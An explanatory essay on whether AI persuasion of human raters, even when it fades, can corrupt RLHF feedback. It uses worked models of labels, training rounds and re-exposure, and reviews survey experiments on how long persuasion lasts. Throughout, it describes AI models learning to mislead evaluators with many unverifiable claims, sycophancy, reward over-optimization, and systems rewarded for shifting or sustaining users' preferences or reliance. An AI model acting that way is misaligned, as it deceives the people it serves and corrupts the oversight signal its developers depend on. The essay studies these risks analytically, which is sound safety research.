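# Whether short-lived persuasion of evaluators can corrupt the feedback that trains AI models

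## How human judgments train a model, and why fading persuasion is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's opinions of their answers. Human raters compare or grade the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as explaining something clearly or using the right tone.

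RLHF relies on the judgment of people who read the model's answers, and language models have become good at changing readers' minds. Experiments find that much of this change fades within weeks or months, but whether the fading protects the feedback is disputed. One view is that people recover their own opinions and can then correct the model. The objection is that an answer can corrupt the feedback even if it sways a person only while she is grading it.

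### From one judgment to an updated model

Suppose a user asks whether a rent cap would make housing cheaper in her city, and the model writes two answers. In answer A, it explains that a cap usually helps tenants who already have a controlled flat, that landlords may respond by letting fewer flats, and that the net effect depends on details the user hasn't given. In answer B, it promises that rents will fall across the whole city and cites a dozen precise figures, several of which don't support that conclusion. Answer A is sounder, but B is more convincing, at least to someone with four minutes and no background in housing economics. A paid rater reads both and clicks "B is better".

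That click is a label, a recorded judgment of one model output. The person who gives it is an evaluator, which here means either a paid rater or an ordinary user whose thumbs up or down the developer uses in training. The feedback signal is all the labels together, as the training process uses them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, the developer trains a model to follow instructions. Evaluators then label pairs of outputs, and the developer uses the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any text a single score for how much evaluators would probably like it. Finally, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm shifts the main model toward answers that scored well.

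To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. If 60% of evaluators choose B, the best-fitting gap r_B − r_A is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 60% choose A, it is about −0.41. The formula includes only the question, the two answers and the click, so what the rater thinks of answer B a week later doesn't affect the scores.

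The effect of the click also reaches well beyond rents. A reward model has to score answers that no evaluator ever read, so it works from features that liked answers tend to share. If a dozen precise figures is one of those features, figure-heavy answers about pensions or vaccines will score well too. (Developers usually subtract a penalty when the main model drifts far from its starting point, because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike the text that evaluators labeled. This slows the drift without changing its direction.)

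A training round is one cycle of producing outputs, collecting labels and updating the model, and developers often run several. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds on small open models. In each round, the latest model answered 1,000 instructions, and the researchers retrained the reward model using the new labels. Over-optimization, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of answering better, tended to shrink from round to round. The gains tapered off after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth under every setting they tried.

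This is decent evidence that repeated labeling repairs errors, but it has a large limitation. Wolf and colleagues simulated the evaluators with a fixed model of seven billion parameters, which would have judged a given pair of answers the same way in any round. The trained model's answers therefore could not change the standard used to judge later ones, as they might with real evaluators.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes three things: the reward developers want, which panels of experts with no time limit could approximate at great expense; the ratings that time-limited people give; and the reward used in training. In the rent example, the experts would favor A, but the rater favors B, and so does the reward model after training. Wolf and colleagues studied the gap between the ratings and the reward model, which fresh labels narrow. Persuasion opens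 a different gap, between what the developer wanted and the ratings, and fresh labels of the same kind may not narrow that one at all.

Lambert describes training on human feedback (RLHF) as now just one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, so a persuasive but false proof earns no reward from a proof checker. They also use other AI models to do some of the labeling. Human labels matter most for questions like the one about rents, where no answer key exists.

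### What a persuasive answer can change

Answer B could change three things in the rater's mind: her standing attitude on an issue, such as how favorably she views rent caps; her belief about a fact, such as whether rents in some other city fell by 30% after a cap; and her verdict on which answer is better. These often change together, but not always. A convinced opponent of rent caps can read answer B, remain just as opposed, and still mark it as the better reply. Another rater might believe the false figure but prefer A because B sounded pushy.

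Most persuasion studies measure attitudes rather than the judgments of AI answers that serve as training labels. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. In the final experiment, which measured behavior, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Neither the opinion shifts nor the donations were grades of an AI's answers.

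The mechanism could plausibly carry over. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it can deploy quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. Answer B is more or less an answer with more claims than its reader can check, and a rater working under time pressure is badly placed to check them.

MIT Sloan describes research on 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used a language model in their work. When they tried to validate its output, the model tried harder to persuade them to accept its suggestion, even where the suggestion was wrong. This is much closer to labeling than a policy debate is, because the employees were judging the model's own output. But they were using a tool at work, and nobody was training a model on their reactions. The model's arguing back also doesn't show that an evaluator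 would give in.

Any argument that persuasion fades must distinguish a rater's attitude from the verdict they recorded. Researchers who follow people over time measure two things about attitudes: the immediate effect, which is the shift straight after exposure to the AI, and retention, which is the share of that shift still present at a later measurement. A rater's enthusiasm for answer B can have zero retention after a month, while the dataset still labels B as the better answer.

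### The reassuring inference, and what its nearest allies argue

The strongest version of the optimist argument accepts that AI is persuasive, but holds that one conversation changes attitudes only modestly and that much of the change soon fades. A rater who was wrongly persuaded by answer B in March has mostly returned to her own views by the time she grades the summer's model. Developers also collect new labels from new people, and they have other correction channels, meaning routes by which people can notice and undo a fault in a model. These include later audits, expert testing, complaints, and returning to an earlier version, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Side-by-side comparison also helps, because the rater sees answer A alongside answer B, while participants in a typical persuasion experiment hear from only one persuader. On this account, evaluators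 can be wrong fairly often, as long as their errors are temporary and somebody checks again.

This claim about training is an inference from the persuasion findings. The writers who come closest to making it are discussing elections and society, and they stress attention as an obstacle more than fading.

Felix Simon, who studies the societal effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reports an estimate that persuading a voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. His doubts are about persuasion outside the experiment, where he argues that it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether it is used for good or bad.

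In a later essay, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) takes up the economist's question of where the effects are if the capability is so strong. The essay looks for them in the November 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. None of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject attracted much of an audience.

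Some of Tadepalli's election evidence is weak, because an advertisement made with AI's help differs from a conversation with a model, and polls miss for many reasons. His explanation for the gap between laboratory and real-world results is better. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Linch (2026) reaches a similar position in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought. He places current AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between the median person and the median professional, and gives more weight to its apparently small real-world effects than to the laboratory results.

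None of the three discusses labels, and the attention bottleneck barely exists in training. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers have run some of the largest persuasion experiments, cautions that it remains unclear to what extent people would choose long, information-dense conversations outside a survey. A voter can delete a text message, but a paid rater has to read the answer, and a user who presses thumbs up has already chosen the conversation. On attention alone, such experiments may reflect labeling conditions fairly well, even if they reveal little about elections. Distrust could still limit persuasion, since a developer can instruct raters to look for faults, and a suspicious reader is harder to win over.

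### Two claims in reply

The objection to the optimist argument contains two separate claims, and either could be true without the other:

- (a) Sway at the moment of labeling is enough to put an error into the feedback signal, however quickly the sway wears off.
- (b) Re-exposure, meaning further persuasive output that reaches a person before the effect of earlier output has gone, can offset the fading.

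Claim (a) doesn't require a lasting change in anyone's views. Once a rater's label enters the dataset, it stays the same even if she later changes her mind, unless someone asks her again. Old labels can also stay in use for a long time. In the best-performing setup that Wolf and colleagues tried, each new reward model was trained on the labels from every round so far, so a label from round one was still in use in round four. This only helped in their simulation. If answers can sway the evaluators, the same practice would also preserve the evaluators' mistakes.

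(a) does need systematic error, meaning label errors that favor the same kind of output. If the many figures in answer B win over some raters and put off about as many, the errors roughly cancel across a large dataset, but if they win over most raters, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of a mistaken preference.

Claim (b) is about the evaluator's state of mind between labels. A rater may read hundreds of outputs in a week, and many users talk to a chatbot every day. If each exposure renews the effect of the last, the evaluator never returns to the independent views that the optimist is counting on. But repeated exposure might also cause boredom or suspicion, in which case (b) would be false while (a) remained true. (b) could also be true without (a). A convincing style might rarely change a verdict immediately, while months of reading slowly change what raters believe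 about housing and therefore which answers look right to them.

Neither claim assumes that a developer or a model intends to persuade. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum, points out that persuasion suits machine learning because the task is short and feedback on it is plentiful. Training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the concern. It argues that existing methods treat human preferences as fixed, and may therefore implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences in ways that people wouldn't want. It compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and finds that every one either leans toward undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. This analysis shows that the incentive can exist, but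 it can't determine how strong the incentive is in an actual labeling operation.

An optimist can concede (a) for any single label but argue that later judgments will outweigh it. That may be true, depending on the kind of judgment. An audit three months later, by someone who can look up what happened to rents, benefits from the delay. The next round's labels mostly don't, because they come from people who finished reading a persuasive answer only a minute earlier, before its effect could fade.

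## Theory: what fading changes in one label and over many training rounds

Simple arithmetic shows how much a delay between reading and judging could matter, and how its effect grows when a developer trains a model repeatedly. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real labeling operation, so how the quantities combine matters more than the percentages.

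### One label

Suppose the sound answer about rent caps is better than the persuasive one by an amount d, in the same units as the Bradley–Terry scores. An evaluator whom nothing has swayed responds to d alone. Persuasion adds something to the weaker answer in her eyes: p0 when she has just read it, and less as the days pass. If h is the half-life, the time in which the effect falls to half its size, then what remains after t days is

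p(t) = p0 · 2^(−t/h)

and the chance that she gives the wrong label is

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − p(t)))

This is the logistic function of p(t) − d, which turns any number into a probability. It gives exactly 50% when persuasion offsets quality.

Let d = 1, p0 = 1.5 and h = 7 days. The half-life is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic; survey experiments measure how long real effects last. Without persuasion, the rater would pick answer B 27% of the time, because people hurry, misread and differ. Immediately after reading B, she picks it 62% of the time. If she waited to give her verdict, that would fall below 50% after about four days, to 44% after a week and to 29% after 28 days, close to the original 27%.

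Her label stays the same after the persuasion fades. With enough labels like hers, a reward model learns a gap r_B − r_A of p(t) − d, where t is the time between reading and clicking. The half-life of the persuasion therefore affects training only if evaluators wait before clicking. The gap is +0.5 if they click immediately and −0.91 if they click 28 days later.

Delaying the verdict is also harder in practice than in the formula. Few people can remember two answers about rent caps for 28 days, and a rater who rereads B before giving her verdict resets t to 0. A delay therefore helps most when she can judge by something other than the text, such as what happened to rents.

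The same formula limits claim (a), that momentary sway is enough. Any amount of persuasion can make individual labels wrong, but the learned preference reverses only if p0 exceeds d. With p0 = 0.5 instead of 1.5, 38% of immediate labels are wrong, but most still favor A, so the reward model still scores A higher. A large quality gap also makes wrong labels less common. If B contained a blunder that made d = 3, only 18% of labels would be wrong at the original p0 of 1.5. The risk is greatest when the better answer is only slightly better, or when its advantage is hard to see in four minutes.

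Persuasiveness that both answers share equally has no effect on the label. If A is as confident and polished as B, and also gains 1.5, the difference between them returns to −1 and the error rate to 27%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of why trained models agree with users' mistakes, note that comparisons determine reward scores only up to an added constant, since the fit depends on differences between scores. So p0 stands for the extra persuasiveness of the weaker answer. A model could shift its readers' opinions a great deal without affecting the labels if its good and bad answers were equally convincing. For the same reason, an experiment that compares people who talked to an AI with people who didn't can't measure p0, because it doesn't compare the persuasiveness of one answer with that of another.

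### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

So far every rater has reacted to B the same way. Suppose instead that its dozen figures add 1.5 for half the raters and subtract 1.5 for the other half, who find them pushy. Raters who like the figures pick B 62% of the time and those who dislike them pick it 8% of the time, so B wins about 35% of all labels. A's share has fallen from 73% to 65%, but the reward model still learns to score A higher.

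Careless labeling has much the same effect. If raters flip their labels at random with probability ε, A's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so with ε = 0.2, 73% becomes 64%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a training formula that corrects for this by dividing by the same factor. It fails only at ε = 0.5, where the labels are pure noise. In practice, reward models tolerate a lot of this noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), one scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark after training with half its labels arbitrary, compared with 0.843 after training on clean labels.

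An error is systematic in the way that matters here only if it depends on the content of the answers, so even a perfectly regular error can be harmless in this respect. A bored rater who always clicks the left-hand answer favors no particular kind of answer, as long as the software shuffles the positions. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a version of this. In its analysis, labels that consistently flip to one side carry the same risk for training as symmetric random noise.

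In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of such an error. They are concerned with raters under psychological strain, who might come to prefer immediate emotional validation, but the algebra applies to any temporary state. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing B by δ, the average probability rises by fδ, however many labels there are. With 100 immediate labels from swayed raters, a developer would estimate B's support at 62%, give or take ten percentage points. Collecting 10,000 such labels would narrow the margin to one point but leave the estimate at 62%.

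In the rent example, δ is 35 points, the difference between 27% and 62%. If B sways only a fifth of the raters, it wins 34% of the labels, and the learned gap is −0.66 instead of −1. B would have to sway about 65% of the raters to win more than half the labels. This supports the optimist's view, because a persuasive style that works on only a minority of raters slows training but doesn't reverse its direction.

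Smaller shifts still matter when the two answers are about equally good, because there is no quality gap to overcome. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, a fifth of the labels shift by 15 points. This raises the favored answer's share of labels from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Optimization then multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. These figures are also illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that the size of the effect in real RLHF systems has yet to be measured.

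Correlation between raters makes such a shift harder to find. Raters often work for the same vendor, follow the same instructions and see outputs from the same model every day. In another of their calculations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but a developer looking for it has much less evidence than the number of raters suggests.

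Shapira and colleagues show that which kind of answer training favors depends on the average log-odds of winning, taken over pairs that contain one answer of each kind, rather than on which kind wins more labels. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of winning and the probability of losing.) Suppose persuasive answers win 62% of the labels in nine pairs out of ten, but fewer than 1% in the tenth, where the false figures are obvious. Their log-odds are about +0.5 in each of the nine pairs and −5 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and training favors the other answers. Rare failures that everyone notices can therefore outweigh many mild successes, at least when the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly.

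### Many training rounds

A training round turns a learned gap into a change in what the model writes. In the standard formula, which Shapira and colleagues also use, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score). Here β is the optimization pressure, the inverse of the penalty λ. If all answers of a given kind have the same score, the log-odds of the weaker kind change by β times the gap. With β = 1,

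new log-odds = old log-odds + p(t) − d

Suppose 5% of the model's answers are the persuasive, weaker kind at the start, which gives them log-odds of −2.94. The log-odds rise by 0.5 a round with immediate labels and fall by 0.91 a round with labels delayed by 28 days.

| Training round | Share of weaker answers, immediate labels | Share of weaker answers, labels after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
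| 1 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 51% | 0.02% |

*Illustrative figures for d = 1, p0 = 1.5 and a half-life of 7 days.*

The evaluators in the two columns are equally easy to persuade and recover equally fast. They differ only in when they give their labels. The immediate column also assumes that all earlier influence on an evaluator is gone before each new comparison, so the error spreads without a lasting change in anyone's views.

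The growth is slow at first. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in each round scales with the share of one kind of answer multiplied by the share of the other, a product that is largest when the two are equally common. In the table, the weaker answers gain three percentage points in the first round and twelve in the sixth. An auditor checking after the first round could easily dismiss the change as chance. For the same reason, a style that the model almost never uses at first hardly spreads.

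Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They used factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of responses to choose from, agreement with the user rose on the questions where the reward favored it and fell on the others. This supports the step from reward gap to behavior, but it provides little evidence about how the gap arose, and agreeing with a user is only one way to persuade a rater.

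The table depends on strong assumptions. One is that training reaches the exact optimum with unlimited data, which real training only approximates. Another is that each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. If the developer instead started each round from the original model, with the same penalty for drifting from it, the share would be 8% after every round. A single round with six times the optimization pressure would reach 51%, so the total pressure behind a tilted reward matters more than the number of rounds.

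The least realistic assumption is that the gap stays constant. Raters may learn to treat a dozen precise figures as a warning sign. Suppose they do after round six, so that p0 falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The gap becomes −0.5, and six more rounds bring the share back down to 5%. The error is therefore reversible in this model, which is probably its most encouraging result. But the correction comes from raters judging better while they are reading, and their recovery a month later still contributes nothing.

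Old labels can delay the repair. If the developer kept training on the labels from every round, as in the best setup of Wolf and colleagues, six rounds of labels favoring B 62% of the time would be mixed with new ones favoring it 38% of the time. The average would stay above 50% until there were as many new rounds as old ones, so persuasive answers would keep gaining for five rounds after the raters had learned to recognize them.

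A developer could also mix in delayed judgments. If about 37% of the labels came 28 days after reading and the rest came immediately, the two groups would balance, and the weaker answers would neither gain nor lose. This assumes that the delayed raters don't reread the answers and that the developer can wait a month for more than a third of its labels.

### Re-exposure between judgments

Claim (b) was that re-exposure can offset the fading. Suppose each exposure adds an amount p, and a fraction r of the total effect survives until the next exposure. In the long run, the level S just after an exposure must satisfy

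S = p + rS, so S = p / (1 − r)

With a seven-day half-life, r is 0.906 for daily exposure, 0.5 for weekly exposure and 0.0625 for exposure every 28 days. The effect settles at about 10.6 times that of a single exposure for the daily reader, 2 times for the weekly reader and 1.07 times for the monthly reader. The monthly reader recovers almost fully between exposures, while the daily reader recovers only slightly.

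Frequent exposure could therefore make weak persuasion matter. Suppose each output adds only 0.15 to how good the weaker kind of answer looks, while d is still 1. After one exposure, a reader chooses wrongly 30% of the time, slightly more than the 27% for a reader with no exposure. A daily reader chooses wrongly more than half the time after ten or eleven days, and eventually 64% of the time. A weekly reader stays at 33%.

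Immediate labels can go wrong even without accumulation, as the six-round example showed. Accumulation matters more for judgments people make between labels, such as audits, complaints and decisions about whether to withdraw a model. An auditor who uses the same chatbot every day for her own work is still at 61% just before her next session, even though she hasn't read any output that day. An auditor who stays away from it for 28 days is back at 29%. On these figures, a developer would do better to choose auditors who rarely use the model, or to give heavy users a break before they judge it.

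These results assume that exposures simply add up, which may well be false. The most obvious problem is saturation, since nobody can become more than fully convinced. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a limit into a model of how people come to rely on an AI adviser. Let ε be the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. It changes from round to round according to

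next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is now the fraction of reliance that fades each round, and η is the strength of the messages that build it. Because η multiplies only the share that doesn't yet follow the advice, each further message has less to work on. Steady exposure leads to η/(η + δ). With daily rounds, a seven-day half-life and η = 0.1, reliance settles at about 51%. Simple addition would give 106%, which is impossible for a share.

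A model from recommender research puts a similar limit on the effect of repetition. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a user's next profile as a weighted average of her inherent tastes, the item she just consumed and her current profile. If she keeps consuming the same kind of item, her profile settles between her inherent tastes and that item, at a point that depends on the weights of those two.

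Counterarguments also keep the effects of repeated exposure from simply adding up. If the daily reader meets an equally strong opposing argument every second day, the effect just after a persuasive output settles at p/(1 + r), or about half the effect of a single exposure. Detection could reduce the effect more, because a reader who starts to recognize the style may discount it. Then p would shrink with repetition, or even turn negative if she comes to resent the style. The formula doesn't show which of these happens to real readers, and only experiments that follow people through repeated exposure can test it.

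### When it pays to keep renewing an influence

People might be re-exposed simply because they use chatbots often, or because training rewards re-exposure. Training could reward it even when each influence fades almost immediately.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions over time, with states, actions, rules for how actions lead from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change which state the person is in, so she may score the same action differently at different times.

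In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he enters an "influenced" state. If it does nothing, he returns to his "natural" state within one step, so the influence fades almost immediately. In the appendix, Bob in his natural state scores doing nothing at +10 and influence at −100, while in his influenced state he scores doing nothing at −100 and further influence at +100.

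Suppose the system maximizes reward moment by moment, with Bob scoring each step according to his state at the time. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points, because natural Bob hates it, and every later one earns 100. Over two steps, constant influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, constant influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. For any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to influence Bob at every step. His quick recovery doesn't protect him, because the constant influence prevents it.

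The result changes with the version of Bob who does the scoring. Over six steps, the payoffs add up as follows.

| Policy over six steps | Bob scores each step as it happens | Bob scores all six at the end | Natural Bob scores all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always influence | 400 | 600 | −600 |
| Never influence | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The example depends on Bob rating further influence very highly once he has been influenced. If he scored each renewal at +5, doing nothing would be the best policy at every horizon. The payoffs were chosen to show that the problem can exist, but whether persuaded users reward further persuasion is an empirical question.

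It is also unclear whether natural Bob's preferences should always take priority. The paper describes a mathematically identical case in which an AI trainer nudges Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she has energy. Many people would favor the influenced Diana's preferences. Some changes of mind are improvements, and forgetting a good argument after a month doesn't make a rater a better judge.

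The paper also proves a general result, Theorem 1. If the long-run average reward after influencing a person is higher than the best average available without influence, then a system with a long enough horizon will do best by influencing her. But the theorem assumes that the person can never return to her original state, so it doesn't cover fading. Bob's case falls outside it because he returns to his original state as soon as the system stops influencing him.

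Oberman does cover fading, and his result gives the optimist some real support. His adviser earns approval each round, and people who rely on it more approve of it more. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that costs c in approval now but builds reliance for later. Building reliance is an investment, so it pays only if the adviser cares enough about the future. The threshold is

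γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

where γ measures how much each round counts compared with the one before it, and α is the extra approval that comes with reliance. A higher δ raises the threshold, because the investment loses its value sooner.

With no fading and the values from Oberman's example (α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01), the threshold is 0.909. If reliance has a half-life of seven rounds, the threshold rises to 0.994, which means the adviser has to look about 176 rounds ahead instead of about 11. If 10% or more of the reliance fades each round, the threshold reaches 1 and building reliance is never worthwhile, however patient the adviser is. So for an AI trained on rewards from a long relationship with a user, fast enough fading could remove any incentive to cultivate the user's reliance.

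But Oberman's adviser has to give up approval now to gain influence later, and fading would reduce that later gain. Answer B in the rent example gives up nothing, since it wins the rater's approval as soon as she has read it. That approval doesn't depend on the persuasion lasting.

This is close to why *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* likens standard training on human feedback to reward judged by the person's final state. Each word fragment the model produces counts as one step. The rater's state may shift as she reads, but she scores the answer only once she has finished, in the state that reading it has left her in. In Bob's case, influence becomes worthwhile after one step under final-state scoring (+100 against +10), but only after three steps under moment-by-moment scoring.

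The comparison is loose, and the paper presents it that way. If a whole reply counts as a single step, the same training looks like short-sighted optimization of one reply at a time. A user who presses thumbs up or down after every turn of a conversation is closer to Bob scoring each step as it happens, and her state can carry over from turn to turn. The final-state reading also assumes that the rater scores each answer in the state that answer produced. A real rater who compares answers A and B has read both, and B may affect how she judges A.

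It also requires assuming that every rater returns to the same starting state before reading each new answer. Even if raters recover completely between labels, as an optimist would hope, an answer that has persuaded the rater by the time they finish reading still earns the higher reward.

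## Survey experiments: how large AI persuasion is at once and months later

Researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, and how much of the change lasts, mostly through online survey experiments about politics. In a typical experiment, participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Some are randomly assigned to exchange messages for several minutes with a model told to argue for one side. The others have a control conversation, often about something unrelated. Both groups then rate the statement again. If the first group ends up 12 points closer to the model's side than the control group, the immediate effect is 12 percentage points.

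The control group is there because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and just thinking about an issue can change an opinion. To measure retention, the researchers contact the same people again weeks or months later, ask the same question and repeat the comparison. The results are averages, so an effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 48 and the rest didn't move.

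### Up to ten months after a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI systems with human debaters and canvassers, has the longest follow-up. In the three studies that measured attitudes, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. Among participants who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

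In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from those three studies, about 69%, rated the same issues again. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten. In this returning group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), or 5% of its original size, and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

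This is the best single piece of evidence for the optimist. About six-sevenths of a large effect had disappeared, even though the persuaders were recent models that had beaten world champion debaters. The donation experiment had a similar result. When the researchers gave its participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving.

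It is clearer that most of the effect faded than how much of it remained. The interval for the remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up (published their plan for it in advance). They did check whether dropout could explain the AI's lead over the human persuaders. People returned at similar rates from both conditions, and the lead remained when the researchers reweighted the data and tried pessimistic assumptions about who was missing.

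The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did, although Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect it to fade faster. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, which gave readers little chance to think of objections, and psychologists have generally found that opinions formed with less thought don't last as long.

### Claims that readers could not sort

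The same study's finding about accuracy matters more for labels than the follow-up does. An automated system extracted the checkable claims from each conversation and looked them up on the web. An unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

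Participants barely noticed the difference in accuracy. After the conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

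This suggests a possible source of systematic error. If raters give credit for information and can't tell which of it is false, a model can earn that credit as easily with false figures as with true ones. In the rent example, that favors answer B. But these are correlations, and nobody had asked the participants to check anything. A paid rater with a search engine and instructions to look for errors should do better, though it would take experiments on raters to show how much better.

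### After one month

Earlier experiments measured persuasion again after about a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The immediate effects were 8.6 and 11.8 points for two versions of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. The researchers contacted participants from the first of the three experiments again a month later. They found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for a participant's first conversation and 42% for the second.

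Some participants in the 2025 experiments read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation, which is closer to what a rater does when she reads a finished answer. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The reported differences imply that the message shifted opinions by about 7 points for each model, so reading alone had around two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

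Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points on average, and raised one small model's from about 6 to about 9 points. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

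The reward model learned to predict belief change within the conversation without any information about what participants would think a month later. So persuasion that mostly fades can still serve as a training signal, at least when someone deliberately uses it that way. It is a separate question whether ordinary developers reward persuasion by accident when they ask raters which answer is better. In these experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

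The other large study with a one-month follow-up, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), had models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report a sample of more than 2,300 people and a typical shift of 2 to 3 points out of 100, roughly a third of which remained a month later. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump after talking to a chatbot that favored him, while Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris.

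Such small movements might never change a decision. The journal's peer review file, titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, includes the objection that a participant who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view. One referee asked for an analysis of the people who switched sides, which the paper's supplement partly provides. Participants who heard the case for Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who heard the case for Trump (interval 1.8 to 4.4). Those who heard the case for Trump were 2.2 points more likely than the Harris group to say they would vote for him (interval 1.0 to 3.4).

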